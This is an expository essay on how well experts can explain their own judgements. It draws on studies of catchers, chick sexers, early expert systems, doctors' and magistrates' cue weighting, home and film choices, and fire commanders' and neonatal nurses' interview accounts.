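Few people learn to catch a ball by following instructions, so practice has no stated rule to replace. A simple calculation shows what a catcher could use instead. Suppose a ball flies in an arc straight towards a fielder who is standing where it will land. It travels horizontally at speed *v* and stays in the air for *T* seconds. If we ignore air resistance and the fielder's height, then after *t* seconds the ball is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) above the ground, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from her is *v*(*T* − *t*). The tangent of the angle at which she looks up is the height divided by the distance:

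tan(angle) = *gt* / 2*v*

The tangent therefore grows at a constant rate. If she is standing too far back, its growth slows, and if she is too far forward, it speeds up. She can reach the right place by running forwards when the growth slows and backwards when it speeds up, without working out where the ball will land. Her gaze then rises more and more slowly throughout the flight.

Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, found that people catch a ball by controlling how their upward angle of gaze to the ball changes, but cannot say how they decide which way to run. When they imagined making a catch, most couldn't describe how the angle would change. Just after catching a ball, many failed to recognise the correct description, and some confidently chose descriptions that would have guaranteed a miss.

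These people gave false answers as well as incomplete ones. Many of the answers were probably guesses about geometry, because the researchers had asked about an angle that most catchers never think about. The confident answers are more revealing, because they show that a person can hold a false theory of how she catches and still catch well, as she doesn't use the theory to catch.

Philosophers often use chick sexers as an example of experts who can see a difference they can't describe, but the difference can be put into words. Chick sexers sort day-old chicks for hatcheries at around 1,000 an hour with about 98% accuracy. They learn mainly by sorting birds while an experienced sexer corrects them. In 1987, the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar consulted an expert sexer, studied photographs and identified a simple cue, whether a small structure in the chick's vent bulges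 outwards. When they explained the cue to people with no experience, accuracy on 18 photographs rose from about 60% to 84%, about the same as a group of experts. However, the cue that helped beginners isn't necessarily the one that experts use.

In *Making Expert Decisions Easier to Fathom*, Hegdé and Bart (2018) trained people in the laboratory to sort computer-generated shapes called digital embryos into two categories. Participants received no rule, only feedback on whether each answer was right. On average they needed 760 trials over about 16 days to become reliably accurate. These new experts then wrote explanations of each decision, which were supposed to be enough on their own for a stranger to sort the shapes.

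Four novices who had performed at chance did somewhat better when they read the experts' explanations, and better still when they saw only the experts' answers. They fell back to chance when the researchers told them that the same material came from other novices. The experts rated their explanations highly whether or not the explanations worked.

The study had only 13 participants, so its details should be read with caution. Hegdé and Bart also point out that an expert may know what she saw but lack the words for it, especially since nobody has a vocabulary for digital embryos. Explanations that pointed to one part of a shape helped novices more than those that described its overall form. Hegdé and Bart warn that training experts to give the more useful kind could mislead. If an expert recognises the overall form, an explanation about one small bump may help a novice but misdescribe how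 the expert decided.

### Why experts don't notice the gaps

People who have learned a subject well also tend to overrate how well they can explain it. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), people who knew more about a topic were more confident that they could explain it, but were surprised by the limits of their understanding when they tried. More educated people were better judges of their general knowledge, but they still overrated their understanding of the subject they had studied most and seemed not to realise how much detail they had forgotten.

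These people were explaining how things work, and a person could do that badly while knowing exactly why she made a choice. The result still bears on self-explanation because forgetting and automatic skill create a similar problem. In both cases the expert once knew the details, still finds the subject familiar, and has no sign of which details she has lost.

Experts also misjudge their listeners. Feldon describes studies by Pamela Hinds in which experts were worse than non-experts at predicting how long novices would take to learn a task. Methods that often improve other people's predictions did not help the experts. In another Hinds study, novices who learned a task from other novices performed it better than those who learned from experts, but those taught by experts did better when they had to adapt the procedure to a new task. The experts had apparently taught the principles but omitted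 specific details, which makes their explanations valuable for understanding a field but less reliable as a record of what they do.

### Programs built from experts' rules

In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists tried to write down what specialists know in expert systems, programs that reasoned with hundreds of if-then rules. A "knowledge engineer" would interview a specialist, turn her answers into rules, run the program on real cases and ask her about its mistakes. The work was so slow that Edward Feigenbaum, who helped found the field, described acquiring knowledge from experts as its bottleneck.

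In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two ways of getting rules for a program to identify 15 soybean diseases from 35 features, such as the time of year and the condition of the leaves. They based one set of rules on what plant pathologists told them. A learning program produced the other set from 290 diagnosed cases. On 340 new cases, the learned rules ranked the correct disease first 97.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the experts' rules.

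Michalski and Chilausky tested how well the rules identified diseases, so their result doesn't prove that the pathologists were unaware of how they made diagnoses. A rule that accurately describes a pathologist's thinking can still perform poorly, because she makes mistakes. To test self-report, Michalski and Chilausky would have needed to compare the stated rules with fresh diagnoses by the same pathologists.

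The comparison also favored the learning program, which could adjust its rules until they fitted hundreds of cases. A person writing rules has to anticipate every combination of symptoms in advance, which is difficult even with perfect self-knowledge. Similarly, most people can tell whether a sentence in their own language is grammatical, but even linguists who spend their lives on the subject can't write a complete grammar.

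Rules from experts can work well when the experts can correct them. MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended treatment for serious infections using rules that its builders wrote with doctors and refined on cases. In a 1979 evaluation, specialists judged its recommendations for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had made them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. The doctors had stated enough of their knowledge for the program to match expert performance on this task.

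Even so, the rules left out much of the doctors' reasoning, as William Clancey discovered when he tried to use MYCIN to teach students. One rule linked alcoholism to certain causes of meningitis, but applied only to patients over 17. The age limit was there because the program shouldn't ask whether a child is an alcoholic, not for any direct medical reason, and the rule didn't explain this. A student could memorise the rule and diagnose correctly while misunderstanding why it worked.

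The experts' rules included the correct soybean disease among the possible diagnoses in more than nine cases out of ten, though they often ranked another disease above it. The pathologists had apparently named most of the symptoms that mattered, but had more trouble stating how much each should count.

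## How experts weigh evidence and how they say they weigh it

Policy capturing compares what experts say with their own judgements, which the soybean study did not do. Researchers estimate from an expert's judgements how much weight she gave each cue, ask her for her own estimate, and call the agreement between the two self-insight.

### Fitting weights to a loan officer's ratings

Suppose the loan officer rates 200 applicants from 0 to 100. Each file contains four cues: income, district, freedom from debt and years in the job. The researcher assumes that each rating is a weighted sum of the cues:

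rating = *a* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *e*

Each *x* is the applicant's value on one cue, and each *w* is the weight the officer gives that cue. The constant *a* sets the general level of her ratings, and *e* is whatever the weighted sum misses, including her own inconsistency. Linear regression finds the weights that minimize the total squared error across all 200 files. The researcher first puts the cues on a common scale, because otherwise the weight for income would depend on whether it was in pounds or thousands of pounds. Each weight then estimates how far the rating would move, on average across the files, if one cue rose by a standard amount and the others stayed the same, which makes it a version of the counterfactual test.

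The officer then divides 100 points among the cues to show how much each one counted. In this invented example, the researcher has rescaled the fitted weights so they also add up to 100.

| Cue | Reported weight | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 70 |
| District | 30 | 25 |
| Freedom from debt | 20 | 5 |
| Years in the job | 10 | 0 |

Researchers often summarise self-insight as the correlation between the two columns. Both columns average 25, so the reported weights differ from their average by 15, 5, −5 and −15, and the fitted weights by 45, 0, −20 and −25. Multiplying these differences in pairs and adding the products gives 1,150. The squared differences sum to 500 for the reported weights and 3,050 for the fitted weights. The correlation is 1,150 divided by the square root of 500 × 3,050, or about 0.93.

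Her account has serious errors, even though her reported weights have a correlation of 0.93 with her fitted weights. She greatly understates how much she relies on income, gives debt four times its real weight, and claims to use years in the job, which had no effect. Anyone who relied on her account would sometimes predict the wrong decision. Suppose one applicant scores 80 on income, 50 on district, 30 on freedom from debt and 20 on years in the job, and another scores 60, 50, 70 and 80. The second applicant wins by 61 to 55 under her reported weights, but the first wins by 70 to 58 under her fitted weights.

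The correlation doesn't reveal these errors, partly because it doesn't depend on how widely the weights are spread. If she had reported nearly equal weights of 28, 26, 24 and 22, the correlation would still have been 0.93. A high correlation therefore shows that a judge knows roughly which cues count more, but she may still name causes that had no effect.

### Doctors who claim more cues than they use

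In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (1995), Evans, Harries and colleagues found errors much like the loan officer's among 35 British family doctors. The doctors read about 130 imaginary patients on a computer and, for each, marked how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The screen listed 13 cues, including the patient's cholesterol level, smoking habits and attitude to treatment. Immediately afterwards, an interviewer asked each doctor which way each cue had influenced the decision, and how strongly on a scale from 0 to 10.

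The table compares what 34 doctors said in the interviews with the weights the researchers could fit for 33 of them. A doctor counts as using a cue if the cue had a statistically significant effect on their ratings.

| Cue | Said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Ratings showed this effect (of 33) | Median stated weight, 0 to 10 | Average fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 | 9 | 0.38 |
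| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 7 | 0.06 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 | 7 | 0.15 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 | 6 | 0.09 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Patient wants treatment | 27 | 16 | 6 | 0.17 |

The doctors were right that cholesterol mattered most, but they greatly overstated the importance of family history. They gave it a stated weight not far below cholesterol's, but its average fitted weight was only about a sixth of cholesterol's. They also gave diabetes and family history the same median stated weight, although diabetes had more than twice the effect.

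The counts of doctors overstate the problem somewhat. With 130 cases, a fitted weight of about 0.1 would usually not be statistically significant, so some doctors who said they used family history may have used it a little. The average weights are more informative because errors in individual estimates tend to cancel out across 33 doctors, and they still show a large gap between what the doctors said and what they did.

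Most of the doctors' errors were claims to have used cues they had not used. When they said they ignored a cue, they usually had. In the false denials described earlier, such as the shoppers who denied that an item's position mattered, people denied factors that are hard to defend. Most of the cues on the doctors' list, however, were medically respectable, so the doctors had little reason to deny using them and good reason to claim they had.

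However, the doctors' explanations sometimes departed from the textbook. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, which would normally strengthen the case for the drug, but 19 doctors said they were less likely to prescribe it to smokers. Some thought the drug would be wasted on smokers, and others wanted to withhold it until the patient stopped smoking. According to the fitted weights, 11 doctors were significantly less likely to treat smokers and three were more likely.

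Evans and colleagues think the doctors knew which risk factors were relevant but couldn't weigh so many at once. If that is right, teaching doctors about a risk factor may change what they say without changing what they prescribe. This explanation also limits Nisbett and Wilson's argument that professionals can report fairly accurately how they weigh evidence because their training gives them rules. Those rules make self-explanations accurate only if professionals follow them, and most of these doctors said they had no protocol for treating high cholesterol or didn't follow the one they had.

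The doctors may instead have been reporting what they paid attention to. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 30 family doctors chose which information to look at while they made prescribing judgements. Their choices resembled the weights they reported but not the weights fitted to their judgements. A doctor who always checks the family history may remember doing so and conclude that it influenced her decisions, even if it seldom changes what she prescribes.

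### Magistrates and the cues they rank first

English magistrates decide whether to release defendants while their cases are adjourned. Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, posted hypothetical cases to magistrates, and 81 responded. Most were lay magistrates, and nine were legally qualified professionals. Nine cues varied independently across the cases, including the seriousness of the offence, the defendant's record, the prosecution's request, and the defendant's gender, race and age. After deciding the cases, the magistrates ranked the cues by importance.

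Dhami modelled their decisions in several ways. One model resembled the weighted sum used for the loan officer. Another, which she called the Matching Heuristic, checked one cue at a time and predicted a harsher decision (custody or bail with conditions) as soon as a cue favoured one. For example, it might predict a harsher decision whenever the offence was serious, regardless of the rest of the file. For 61 of the 81 magistrates, the best version of the Matching Heuristic used just one cue. Only 13 of these 61 had ranked that cue first, and about seven would have done so if they had ranked the cues at random.

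Magistrates' full rankings also agreed poorly with the order implied by the Matching Heuristic. Dhami measured the agreement for each magistrate with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.09. Compared with the heuristic's order, magistrates ranked the legally relevant cues higher and gender, race and age lower.

These results are weaker evidence of poor self-insight than they seem, because the model was fitted to only 27 decisions per magistrate. It always yields a most important cue, even for a magistrate whose choices follow no clear pattern. When Dhami tested the Matching Heuristic on seven further cases, it predicted 66% of decisions correctly, compared with 59% for the weighted sum and 63% for a model that counted the cues favouring a harsher decision. For 57 of the magistrates, the model that best fitted the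 original cases was not the one that best predicted the new ones.

Errors in the model could also explain part of the gap between the legal and personal cues. If the model's rankings were random, every cue would have an average rank near the middle. Because the magistrates ranked the legal cues near the top and gender and race near the bottom, they would then seem to overstate the legal cues and understate gender and race. Some magistrates may also have known that a defendant's gender had swayed them but been unwilling to write it down. The average weights in the prescribing study avoid the problem of random rankings, so they are better evidence that professionals claim to use cues they don't.

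It is unclear whether self-insight declines with experience. Later writers often cite *Analyzing the use of information in investment decision making* (Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, 1972) for the idea that stockbrokers with longer careers knew less about how they weighed information, which would fit the theory that practice makes steps automatic. But Slovic and colleagues told readers to treat their experiment as an illustration of a method, because its sample and cases were limited. Among Dhami's magistrates, years of experience barely correlated with how well the two rankings agreed (0.10, not statistically significant). Her imprecise model would make a real decline harder to detect, so neither study gives much reason to think experience improves or harms self-insight.

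### When the fitted weights are wrong

Policy-capturing studies usually treat the fitted weights as the judge's true policy and check the reported weights against them. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that both are attempts to recover that policy, one by statistics and the other by asking the judge. A mismatch may therefore reflect the researcher's misunderstanding of the policy rather than the judge's lack of self-insight.

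Correlated cues are one source of error in the fitted weights. If two cues correlate at 0.9, the standard error of each weight is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were unrelated. Evans and colleagues kept every correlation between cues below 0.2 by generating their patients at random, but this made the task unfamiliar. In a real clinic, a doctor might look mainly at one risk factor because others usually accompany it, and could reasonably say that she takes them all into account. When a researcher makes the factors vary independently, that one factor no longer indicates the others, and her self-report looks less accurate than it would in practice.

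The weighted sum may also be the wrong model. Suppose the loan officer ignores debt when an applicant has a high income but looks at it closely when the income is low. A regression without a term for this combination gives debt the same modest weight for every applicant. If she says debt matters a great deal, she seems to exaggerate, although she is right about the low-income applicants. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) asked two stockbrokers to rate the growth potential of shares from 11 factors. For both brokers, the effect of some factors depended substantially on the values of others.

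A linear model can give the wrong weight to even a single cue. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, give the example of a buyer who wants a house that is neither too small nor too large. A straight line fitted to her ratings could be almost flat, so the model would give size a weight near zero. If she said that size was important to her, the researcher would wrongly conclude that she had named a factor that didn't affect her ratings.

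A judge may also know her policy but find it hard to express in numbers. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that people could recognise their own policies among those of other judges, so they know more about how they judge than their reported weights show. But recognising a policy is easier than describing it. A person might recognise hers by one distinctive weight and have little idea of the rest, and when a colleague asks for her reasons, she has to describe her policy without a list to choose from.

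*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports a similar test, in which 32 family doctors tried to pick out their own policies from sets that included their colleagues' policies. They were no better at identifying the weights they had stated than the weights fitted to their judgements.

Finally, people don't always apply the same weights. Cash and Oppenheimer had 239 members of the public choose among imaginary homes, then do it again with different homes a day or two later. Each session had only 14 choices because the researchers thought the hundred or more judgements in older studies tired people and pushed them into simpler strategies. In the first session, the weights people reported correlated at about 0.54 with the weights fitted to their choices. But the fitted weights from the two sessions correlated at only 0.47. The researchers think this was mostly because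 people applied their preferences inconsistently. The reported weights were steadier, with a correlation of 0.76 between sessions.

These correlations compared different people on the same feature, such as commuting time. People who said commuting mattered more to them than it did to others tended to be right. A shared theory about what home buyers care about could not produce these correlations, because it would lead everyone to report much the same weights.

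The reported weights also predicted later choices almost as well as the fitted ones. Weights fitted to the first session predicted 84% of choices in the second, while the weights people reported in the first session predicted 82%. The 82% depended partly on people's choices, because the researchers used those choices to work out which sizes, prices and so on each person preferred. Even so, a reported weight that doesn't match one set of choices may still describe a person's usual preferences well.

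### Homes, films and paid observers

The best recent test of self-insight deals with several of these problems. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had American adults make 100 choices between two homes to rent or between two films. Participants saw nine features of each option, such as a home's size and kitchen quality or a film's plot and dialogue. The homes were imaginary, but the films were real, and participants had to watch the trailer for one they had chosen. The instructions told them to notice how they were choosing but didn't mention that they would later have to explain it.

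The researchers did not assume that everyone used a weighted sum. They also considered three shortcuts: using only one feature, giving equal weight to every feature that counted at all, and noting which option was better on each feature without considering by how much. These shortcuts can be combined, which gave six possible methods including the full weighted sum. For each method, the researchers calculated a value *V* for each option and assumed that people usually, but not always, chose the option with the higher value:

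probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(*V*(A) − *V*(B))))

When *b* is large, the person nearly always chooses the option with the higher value, and when *b* is zero, she chooses at random. The researchers found the weights and method that made each person's 100 choices most likely, penalizing more flexible methods. They tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose methods they knew, and it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them. The full weighted sum, which older studies had assumed everybody used, best described only 40% of the real participants.

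Participants then reported how much they had cared about each feature and whether they had used each shortcut. Morris and colleagues correlated each person's nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The table gives the averages. The observer figures are calculated from the reported differences between the two groups.

| Choices | People | Average correlation | Average without people who used only one feature | Paid observers |
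|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same set for everyone | 237 | 0.80 | 0.75 | About 0.63 |
| Homes, new set for each person | 251 | 0.86 | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Films | 235 | 0.57 | 0.52 | About 0.32 |

About half the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, and most of them could say which one. Relying on one feature is easy to report, but excluding these people lowered the average correlations only slightly. The results also did not depend on people simply knowing which features they had ignored. When the researchers compared only each person's three most heavily weighted features, the average correlations were 0.71 and 0.80 for the homes and 0.42 for the films.

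A correlation can be high even when the errors are large, so the researchers also measured the gap between the reported and fitted weights. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average gap was 0.12 or 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films. These errors are small for a feature that dominates a person's choices, but an error of 0.21 could make a feature with no effect seem to matter.

People were less accurate about their method than about their weights. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported whether they had used each of the three shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected by chance. Individual accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance. People who considered themselves good at introspection were no more accurate than others, so that confidence is a poor reason to trust their accounts.

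The observer comparison was much stricter than the one Nisbett and Bellows used in the 1970s, in which the observers never saw the file. Here, each observer watched all 100 choices made by one participant, then answered the same questions about that person's weights and shortcuts. The researchers paid observers more for accurate answers but gave the choosers no such incentive. The observers had seen the same options and choices that the researchers used to fit the weights, so in principle they could have worked the weights out. The choosers were still more accurate. Their reported weights explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' estimates did for homes, and five times as much for films.

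This is good evidence that the choosers had privileged access, but they may not have got it by observing their own thinking. Someone may already know that she hates small homes and report that as her reason. Morris and colleagues doubt this is the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about their choices, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in age, race and other characteristics. They accept that these findings don't rule it out.

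The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for the homes. On average, the scientists expected a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights, but the actual figures were 0.80 and 0.86. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher, and senior academics gave the lowest predictions, averaging 0.32. The scientists thus underestimated how well people know what matters to them. They were more accurate about how well people know the way they combine these factors, predicting almost exactly how many would report all three shortcuts correctly.

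### From choosing a home to treating a patient

Morris and colleagues' results are strong evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's boldest conclusion, that people explain their choices correctly only when a general theory about behavior happens to fit. The results also weaken the older policy-capturing evidence, since some judges who seemed to lack self-insight may have been using a method that the researchers' model could not represent. A doctor's stated weights are therefore more credible than researchers in the 1970s would have thought.

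However, the participants were members of the public expressing their own preferences. The features appeared in a labelled table, so participants did not have to find the relevant information themselves. A radiologist first has to find the signs in the film, and a fixed list of signs would miss an influence like the referral note. Morris and colleagues did not test whether people can report the effects of subtle visual cues, but they suggest doing so.

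The participants were also new to the task and had been told to pay attention to how they chose, whereas the golfers who remembered little of a routine putt had practised putting for years. Reports about a new task are therefore weak evidence about skills that have become automatic.

These differences don't fully explain why the family doctors did worse. The doctors too saw labelled cues in an unfamiliar computer task, and they reported their weights immediately afterwards. Evans and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to every doctor's decisions, which may have misrepresented how some of them decided, and the doctors had 13 cues to weigh rather than nine. To test how much the statistical model mattered, researchers could use Morris and colleagues' method with doctors making prescribing decisions and pay other doctors to act as observers.

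Doctors also have professional reasons to say they used certain cues. A doctor who says that family history made no difference to her prescriptions is admitting that she ignored something she was taught to consider, whereas someone choosing an imaginary home loses nothing by saying that she cared only about the kitchen.

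## Fire commanders, nurses and the interviews that recover their cues

The family doctors in the prescribing study worked from a list of 13 labelled cues, but a fire officer has to notice for himself what matters in a burning building, often within seconds. Afterwards he may be unable to say what he noticed. Naturalistic decision making is the study of how experienced people decide when the stakes are high, time is short and information is incomplete. Researchers in this field have developed a kind of interview that draws out cues experts don't mention at first.

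According to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), the field took shape in 1989, when 30 researchers met to compare how firefighters, naval officers, nuclear plant operators and others make decisions. The US Navy wanted to know how its officers decide under stress after its warship *Vincennes* mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The study that set the field's direction had been completed before the 1989 meeting.

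### Officers who saw no decision to make

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers, who averaged 23 years of firefighting, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 decision points, moments when more than one course of action was open. The researchers had expected officers under pressure to compare only two options instead of many, which they thought was a radical idea, but the officers had compared options at fewer than 12% of these points. At 127 of the 156, the officers said they had recognised the kind of situation they were in and had done what such situations call for.

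Most officers did not feel that they had made a decision. The interviewers sometimes had to suggest an alternative, or ask what a foolish novice might have tried, to establish that one existed. When officers did compare options, they usually chose based on one consideration, such as safety or speed. Eight of the 18 comparisons came from a single week-long fire at an oil pumping station that was unlike any fire the local officers had seen.

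The officers were probably not just saying what the researchers wanted to hear, because the interviewers first asked questions designed to bring out rules and deliberate comparisons, and turned to other explanations only when officers insisted they had used neither. But the officers could report only on conscious comparison. Klein (2015), in *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, argues that experienced people don't examine the other options subconsciously either. Interviews can't establish that, because people can't report a process they never noticed. The researchers also had to infer much of what they coded, and they did not formally check whether different coders would classify the decisions the same way.

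### From recognition to action

Klein and his colleagues turned these findings into the recognition-primed decision model. In this model, cues such as the colour of smoke or the feel of a roof lead the commander to recognise a familiar kind of situation. This recognition gives him a goal he can achieve, further cues to watch, expectations about what will happen next, and a typical action. If he has time, he imagines carrying out the action. He goes ahead if it seems to work, changes it if it nearly works, and otherwise moves on to the next most typical action. He therefore takes the first workable option without asking whether it is the best. If events contradict his expectations, he reassesses the situation.

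*Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes three versions of the process. In the simplest, the commander recognises the situation and acts immediately, as when he sees that a fire has spread beyond his crew's control and calls for more crews. In another, he runs through the typical action in his mind before giving the order. In the most complex, he considers several actions one after another.

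A rescue from a highway overpass shows the complex version. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down across the metal supports of a road sign, while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander took less than a minute to decide how to secure her. He first thought of the usual rescue harness, which fastens from the front, but he imagined turning her over to attach it and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a rescue strap for similar reasons. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can be fastened from behind, and ordered one.

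The woman slipped through the belt because it was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat. A crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that a rope tied to her wrists would have been simpler.

Like a chess master's report of the moves she considered, the commander's account is better evidence of which options he weighed than of why he thought of the harness first or never thought of the rope.

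### The captain's sixth sense

In the best-known case from the fire study, a captain took his crew into a house and directed water at flames in a back room, but the water didn't have the effect he expected. He couldn't recognize what was wrong, but he ordered his men out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. He had not suspected that the main fire was in the basement. He credited his decision to a "sixth sense".

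Klein and colleagues concluded that the captain had reacted to a mismatch between the fire and his expectations. Water should have cooled the room, and a fire that hot should have been loud. His own description supports this conclusion. He said that the room was unusually hot and quiet, that he could feel the heat because he kept the ear flaps of his mask open, and that "the quietness got me".

But he was describing a fire from ten years earlier, and he had since learned that it was in the basement. The floor had muffled the noise, which explains why the room was so hot and yet so quiet. Knowing this may also have made the heat and quiet stand out more in his memory than they had at the time. Even if he remembered them perfectly, he couldn't know whether he would have left a room that was hot but noisy, or one that was quiet but cool. The explanation is plausible, and better than a sixth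 sense, but it is still a reconstruction by the captain and his interviewers.

The story also became neater with retelling. In the original report's detailed account, the captain was still inside when the floor gave way, and he escaped through a window. He had sent one man out to rest, then stayed behind because the others thought that man was missing. Klein's book *Sources of Power* (1998) describes what is apparently the same fire, but the captain is a lieutenant, the house has one storey instead of two and a half, and the floor collapses as soon as everyone is out. Klein may have changed details to simplify the story or protect the officer's identity. In the book, the officer believes he has extrasensory perception until close questioning brings out the heat and the quiet, and by the end of the interview he can see how he used his experience. So his explanation changed while researchers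 with their own theory of intuition were questioning him.

### How the interview works

The questioning developed into a procedure called the critical decision method. The interviewer and the expert first choose an incident, preferably from the past three months, in which someone less experienced might have failed. The expert tells the story with few interruptions. Together they build a timeline, often with a map, and go back through it. At each point where the expert's understanding changed, the interviewer asks what the expert saw and heard, was trying to achieve and expected to happen. At each decision point, the interviewer asks what else the expert could have done and where a novice would have gone wrong. Some interviewers finish with "what if" questions, such as whether the captain would have stayed if the room had been cooler.

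Klein and colleagues knew about Nisbett and Wilson's work and tried to avoid the questions that had produced false answers. They write that they never simply asked an officer why he had acted, but asked him to recreate what he was seeing, hearing and thinking at a particular moment. However, their interview guide also included questions about how the officer had selected an option and what rule he was following, which comes close to asking why.

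By Ericsson and Simon's standards, a question that experts can answer from memory, such as "What could you hear?", is better than one they answer only from general knowledge, such as "What would a novice have done?" The "what if" questions resemble the counterfactual test of a cause, but experts can only guess at the answers.

Memory is another difficulty. The interviewers asked firefighters for their "best stories", as *Sources of Power* puts it, and 13 of the 32 incidents had happened more than a year earlier, four of them more than five years earlier. Klein and MacGregor argue that people remember such events well because they were vivid, sometimes with lives at stake, and people have thought and talked about them since. Talking about an event may preserve the memory, but it also gives people time to settle on a version that makes sense.

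The researchers acknowledged these limits. They offered the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for their model.

### An explanation that the radar tape contradicted

Nobody records everything a fire officer sees, so researchers can seldom check an account like the captain's. They were better able to check a naval officer's account because the radar tape survived. Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley was in charge of air defence on the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester*. He saw a blip leave the Kuwaiti coast and believed almost at once that it was an Iraqi Silkworm missile. American A-6 aircraft had been flying over the same area, and on his radar they looked the same as the missile and moved at the same speed. The missile flew at about 1,000 feet and the aircraft at 2,000 to 3,000, but that radar didn't show altitude.

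Riley was right, but he couldn't explain how he had known, and he came to believe it was extrasensory perception. When Klein and others interviewed him in 1993, he said the blip had seemed to accelerate, but the tape showed no acceleration. Riley also said he had known within five seconds. The radar updated about every four seconds, so he could not yet have seen the three positions he needed to detect a change in speed.

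Rob Ellis, of Britain's Defence Research Agency, eventually suggested an answer. Radar reflections from the land hid low objects for longer than high ones, so the missile first appeared farther from the coast than the aircraft usually did. Riley may have sensed this unusual distance as speed. He agreed that Ellis might be right, but his agreement is weak evidence because he had already accepted two other explanations. A stronger test would be to show radar officers blips that first appear at different distances and see which ones alarm them.

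Riley's expectations may have mattered too. He had imagined himself in the place of the Iraqi missile crew and concluded that they would have to fire soon or lose their chance. He had warned his own crew about an hour before the attack and again a few minutes before it. Because he was expecting a missile, he might have taken an aircraft for one as well.

He gave the order to fire only after a second radar showed, about 44 seconds after the blip appeared, that it was flying at 1,000 feet. The altitude reading is therefore a likely cause of the order, and one he could easily report. He was mistaken about why he had become suspicious earlier.

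### What the nurses noticed

In 1993, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter published a study of 22 experienced nurses who cared for premature babies, some weighing less than two pounds. An infection can kill these babies before antibiotics take effect, but the nurses could sometimes recognise one before blood tests detected it. When Crandall asked how, they said it was intuition or experience and had nothing to add. She then asked each nurse to describe a particular case, and the nurses remembered in detail what had caught their attention.

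Crandall combined their answers into a master list of cues and patterns. According to *Sources of Power*, almost half the cues were missing from the medical literature, and some were the opposite of the signs in adults. For example, infection tends to make adults more irritable but premature babies less so. An experienced nurse would take it as a warning if a baby that had always cried when lifted to be weighed did not cry one day. The nurses often responded to several subtle changes together, none of which would have meant much alone.

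Specialists in newborn medicine then checked the list. Kahneman and Klein report that Crandall and a colleague also confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and created a training programme that has spread widely through the profession.

*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) used the same method to study how nurses detect necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease that destroys part of a baby's bowel. Nineteen nurses described how their concern had grown as signs accumulated. Early on they noticed a swelling belly, or milk left in the stomach. As they became more worried, they also mentioned changes in colour and activity, and more frequent pauses in breathing or drops in heart rate. Nursing textbooks already included the common signs, but often listed early and late ones together and had little on signs outside the abdomen. The interviews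 added the order of the signs and how nurses combined them. For example, one or two early bowel signs called for closer watching, while two or more together with signs of infection usually led the nurse to call a doctor or senior nurse.

### A useful cue may not be the cause

A training programme needs cues that predict infection. To explain why a nurse raised the alarm, we need the cues that alarmed her, which may be different. An infection can make a baby greyer and quieter. Suppose a nurse became worried only because of the colour. When an interviewer asks what else she noticed, she remembers that the baby was quiet. Quietness is a sign of infection and belongs in the training programme, but it did not cause her alarm.

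The checks on Crandall's list do not show what alarmed a particular nurse on a particular day. Specialists can judge whether a sign fits what they know about infection, and nurses at another hospital can confirm that they look for it too. But nurses at different hospitals could agree because they share beliefs about sick babies, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect.

The list is some evidence against that explanation. Nurses repeating textbook theory would not have produced so many signs that the textbooks lacked or that contradicted what doctors know about adults, so at least some of their knowledge probably came from watching babies. But a nurse who has learned over the years that sick babies go quiet can add this to her account of any case, and Militello notes that nurses also pass such knowledge on to one another. Militello's nurses sometimes gave irritability as a warning sign, the opposite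 of the change that Crandall's nurses described. Both signs may be valid, since the two illnesses differ. Still, if either more crying or less can count as a warning, a nurse looking back could find one in almost any baby.

Hindsight can also make a cue seem more predictive than it is. Suppose 10 of 100 babies develop an infection, and eight of them had gone quiet beforehand. Nurses who describe only the infected babies will mention quietness 80% of the time. But if 36 of the 90 healthy babies also had a quiet day, only eight of the 44 quiet babies were infected, or 18%, compared with 10% of the whole group. This is a real danger on these wards, since Militello says all the early signs of the bowel disease are likely to appear at some point in a baby's stay.

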